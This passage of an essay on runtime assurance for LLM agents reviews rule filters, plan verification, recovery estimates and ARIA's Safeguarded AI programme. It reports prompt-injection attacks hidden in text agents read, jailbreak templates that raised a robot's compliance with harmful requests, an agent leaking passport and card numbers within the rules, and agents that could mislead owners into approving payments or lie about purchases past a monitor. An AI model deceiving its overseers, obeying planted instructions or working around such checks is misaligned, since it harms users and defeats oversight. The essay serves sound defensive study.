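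Yu and colleagues tested the surviving rules on the airline and shop tasks in τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. With a second model, Llama 3.3, violations at the airline fell from 86.9% to 7.1%, and the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 22.8% to 46.8%.

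The filter doubled the success rate mostly by blocking bad changes, since the right answer was often to leave the booking alone. In 250 filtered runs, the Llama agent made only 28 changes to the database. It succeeded in 117 runs, so in at least 89 of them it changed nothing. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes the same effect with a few hand-written checks. A check can stop a wrong change that would otherwise go through silently, saving a task that the agent could not have rescued later.

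Performance falls much more when the agent has to act on things it discovers for itself. Yu and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a bill.

| Setting | Attacks succeeding, no filter | With filter | Ordinary tasks completed, no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
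| Workplace chat | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel booking | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Email and files | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

Most of the rules allow an action only if the user named the recipient, web address or file involved. In banking, the rules also allow recipients from the account's payment history. This stops nearly all the attacks, but it also blocks many ordinary tasks in the chat setting, where the agent often has to look up whom to contact. With the filter, the agent fails six out of seven tasks in that setting, too many for a firm to keep using it, however safe it is.

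These tests also included cases similar to the purchasing agent's fraudster. In the banking tests, 8 of 288 attacks misled the agent into sending money to someone already in the payment history, which the policy allows. The benchmark counts these as failed attacks because the money did not reach the attacker.

A blocked call can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task, for instance after it has cancelled one booking but before it has made the next. To deal with this, *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent first write a plan with branches for the possible results of each step. A proof program then tries to show that every path through the plan obeys the rules. A monitor still checks each call, and when it blocks one, the agent can return to the plan. The plan resembles the stored one in Black-Box Simplex, except that the language model may depart from it and the proof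 sometimes fails.

A plan can also enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, which a monitor can't do. One benchmark requires the agent to read every file back after writing it, and the proof program can reject a plan that leaves this step out.

Soteria recorded no violations on 207 tasks with any of four models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation when guarded by Soteria, against 52% unguarded, and the cost per task rose from 32 to 80 cents. On long tasks with files and documents, the figures were 18.6% with Soteria and 11.6% without. The unguarded model finished 30.2% of those long tasks, but broke a rule in most of the ones it finished. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) counts safe successes, unsafe successes and failures separately, which shows how many completed tasks involved a violation.

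The monitor enforces the same formal rules that the experimenters used to count violations. They spent a few hours per benchmark preparing these rules, 98 formulas in all, and corrected some and added missing ones while auditing the results. The count of zero violations is therefore good evidence that the monitor does what its designers intended, but much weaker evidence that the formulas capture everything the written policies meant. The same caution applies to *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), whose system, Agent-C, checks the rules while the model is still generating its command. Open-weight models followed the rules 38% of the time unguarded, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

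### An envelope for a shopping cart

None of these rule systems computes from which states the agent can still recover. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, bring over that part of control theory as well. They define a margin, ℓ, by outcomes in the world and not by the agent's words. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a state z is then

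V(z) = max over policies (min over time ℓ)

V(z) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have, starting from state z, if it acts to keep that minimum as large as possible. The state z is the agent's internal summary of the text it has read, since it cannot observe the world directly. The safe set contains the states where V is zero or more.

In one test, the agent had to get a cart under $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. Only the total at checkout counts, so a $90 cart is still recoverable if its five most expensive items cost more than $40 together. Removing a cheap item first can make the cart unrecoverable, even though the total goes down. Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, ReGuard, to estimate V and choose the recovery actions. It met the budget from seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o did equally well without special training, so the test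 does not show that the training is needed for a problem this simple.

The harder test was to steer a simulated vehicle past obstacles using a written description of their positions. ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8%. GPT-5, on its lowest reasoning setting and instructed to act as a safety filter, reached the goal in 39.5% and crashed or left the road in 59.4%. A filter that received the simulator's true state still failed in 13.2% of runs. ReGuard also overestimated its own backup, detecting only 56% of the actions from which its recovery would fail, so it falls far short of a verified backup controller.

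Pandya and colleagues also trained a version of a common guardrail that detects danger and refuses to continue. It had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation ended as soon as it refused, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

They acknowledge that the method needs a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes, and that nobody has one for many of the tasks people give to agents. A person's reaction, for example, is harder to simulate than a cart total. In a further test, the agent could only give advice, and another language model played the driver. When that driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, adding ReGuard reduced failures from 67.8% to 57.1%. No human drivers took part, so the result depends on how well one language model imitates a person being advised by another model.

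### Any controller, but not any effect

The best argument for using runtime assurance on general-purpose agents is that its guarantee assumes nothing about the primary controller. An evaluator who can't interpret today's model or next month's could still say what neither of them will do. The experiments give this some support. Two unrelated models attempted payments to the attacker in more than 40% of attacks, and the rules that NOMOS compiled for banking blocked every one.

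However, the guarantee covers only the effects included in the model of consequences. Unlike a neural network driving a car, which can't change how the brakes work, an agent can change what the monitor counts as evidence, because some of that evidence comes from people the agent talks to. In the airline tests, missing user confirmation was the most common reason for a block, accounting for 61% of blocks with one model and 66% with the other. If the purchasing agent gives the owner a misleading reason for a payment and the owner approves it, the monitor passes the payment, correctly by its own rules, and the ledger shows nothing wrong.

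One of the attacks on the Llama agent exploited a similar gap. The agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named for a different purpose. This broke no rule, because the policy only prohibited sending such details to addresses the user hadn't named. A designer can add a rule for this case, as for the other hazards that incomplete specifications miss. But the gap matters more as agents improve, because a more capable agent can find more combinations of permitted actions and may write more persuasive messages.

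To apply runtime assurance to an agent that communicates with people, the designer would need a model of how they respond to what it tells them. If that model allows for every possible response, no email would count as safe to send. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids this problem for cars by assuming limits on how other drivers behave, but nobody has comparable limits on how far a message can mislead its reader.

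The design therefore transfers well where a program can count the effects, such as money spent, files deleted, permissions granted and recipients contacted, but badly where the harm depends on what somebody comes to believe or decides to do.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), the most ambitious proposal in this area, describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. For the purchasing agent, the world model is the ledger and its payment rules, the specification is the $500 limit, and the verifier is the program that checks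 the induction.

Zheng and colleagues support explicit world models for machines that run on large AI models, but they doubt that world models can be fully reliable. In open environments, the link between what sensors measure and a concept such as "pedestrian" is often incomplete, and they write that better perception alone can't remove the resulting uncertainty. They recommend treating a world model as a boundary that engineers keep checking rather than as the truth. They would also use large AI models to help build the world model, but not to control the machine directly.

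*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the world model doesn't have to describe everything, only the effects that bear on the specification, and that it can overestimate those to be safe. This is convincing for the ledger, since a model of it can ignore the weather, but less so for emails, where overestimating the effects would rule out every message. Setting a limit on the probability of harm would avoid that, but somebody would have to estimate the probability. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 of an agent's emails seriously mislead anyone, an evaluator would need about 30,000 emails that people had checked and found harmless. The estimate would apply only to the agent that wrote them, so the design would lose the advantage of a guarantee that holds for any controller.

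Specifications raise a separate doubt, since proving that a system follows a rule doesn't help if the rule is wrong. The largest programme working on these ideas is Safeguarded AI, run by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Ammann acknowledges the problem in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the programme's thesis, writing that trust will come to rest on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. The programme therefore funds tools that help people write and audit specifications, for instance by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable. This would let humans spend their time checking whether the specifications are right, which a proof can't do, but it doesn't mean they will find what the specifications leave out.

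The programme has changed a good deal since it began in 2024. It originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". It also planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose, but David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain most of the required abilities anyway, and that he thought he would probably have selected no team.

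ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the mathematical tools. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also writes that international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall, mathematically proven correct, to protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a funding call, open until 1 July 2026, to find out which security-critical systems people can already verify.

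ARIA says it made the change partly for speed, because software projects produce results sooner than industrial ones. An adequate world model is also easiest to get for software, since a programming language defines what each instruction does. If the firewall works, it will be strong evidence that formal proof is practical at a scale where it wasn't before. It will provide little evidence about whether anyone can write a world model for an agent that negotiates, advises or persuades.

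### Training the agent to stop

Instead of relying on a filter, a developer could train the agent so that it rarely needs one. For instance, the developer could train it to give up a task and report back whenever the only way to finish is to work around a rule.

Such training would make an agent easier to predict in the cases where a filter helps least. When the purchasing agent reaches its limit, the owner could expect it to stop and report rather than look for a supplier who would invoice tomorrow. Training could also cover rules that nobody has formalised, because a trained model can respond to the meaning of an instruction.

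Safety training can hold up in one test and fail in another. Without RoboGuard, the simulated robot relied on GPT-4o's own safety training. Ravichandran and colleagues found that it complied with 1.3% of the harmful requests when they asked directly, but with 82.3% when they put the requests into a ready-made jailbreak template. An evaluator who tested only direct requests would have badly underestimated the risk.

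Even the lower figure may be too high. If the robot received 100 such direct requests and complied with each independently at that rate, the chance of at least one harmful plan would be about 73%. Most users would never make such requests, so harmful plans would be rarer in ordinary use. But nobody can predict which request will succeed, and a low rate doesn't limit the damage a single run can do.

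Rates also differ between models. In the travel-booking tests, Yu and colleagues found that hidden instructions succeeded in 10.0% of attacks on one unfiltered model and 60.7% of attacks on Llama 3.3. A firm that switches models therefore has to measure the rate again, but its $500 limit still holds without new tests. The limit can't prevent an agent from staying within budget and lying about what it bought, so the firm has to rely on the agent's training and on somebody checking the deliveries.
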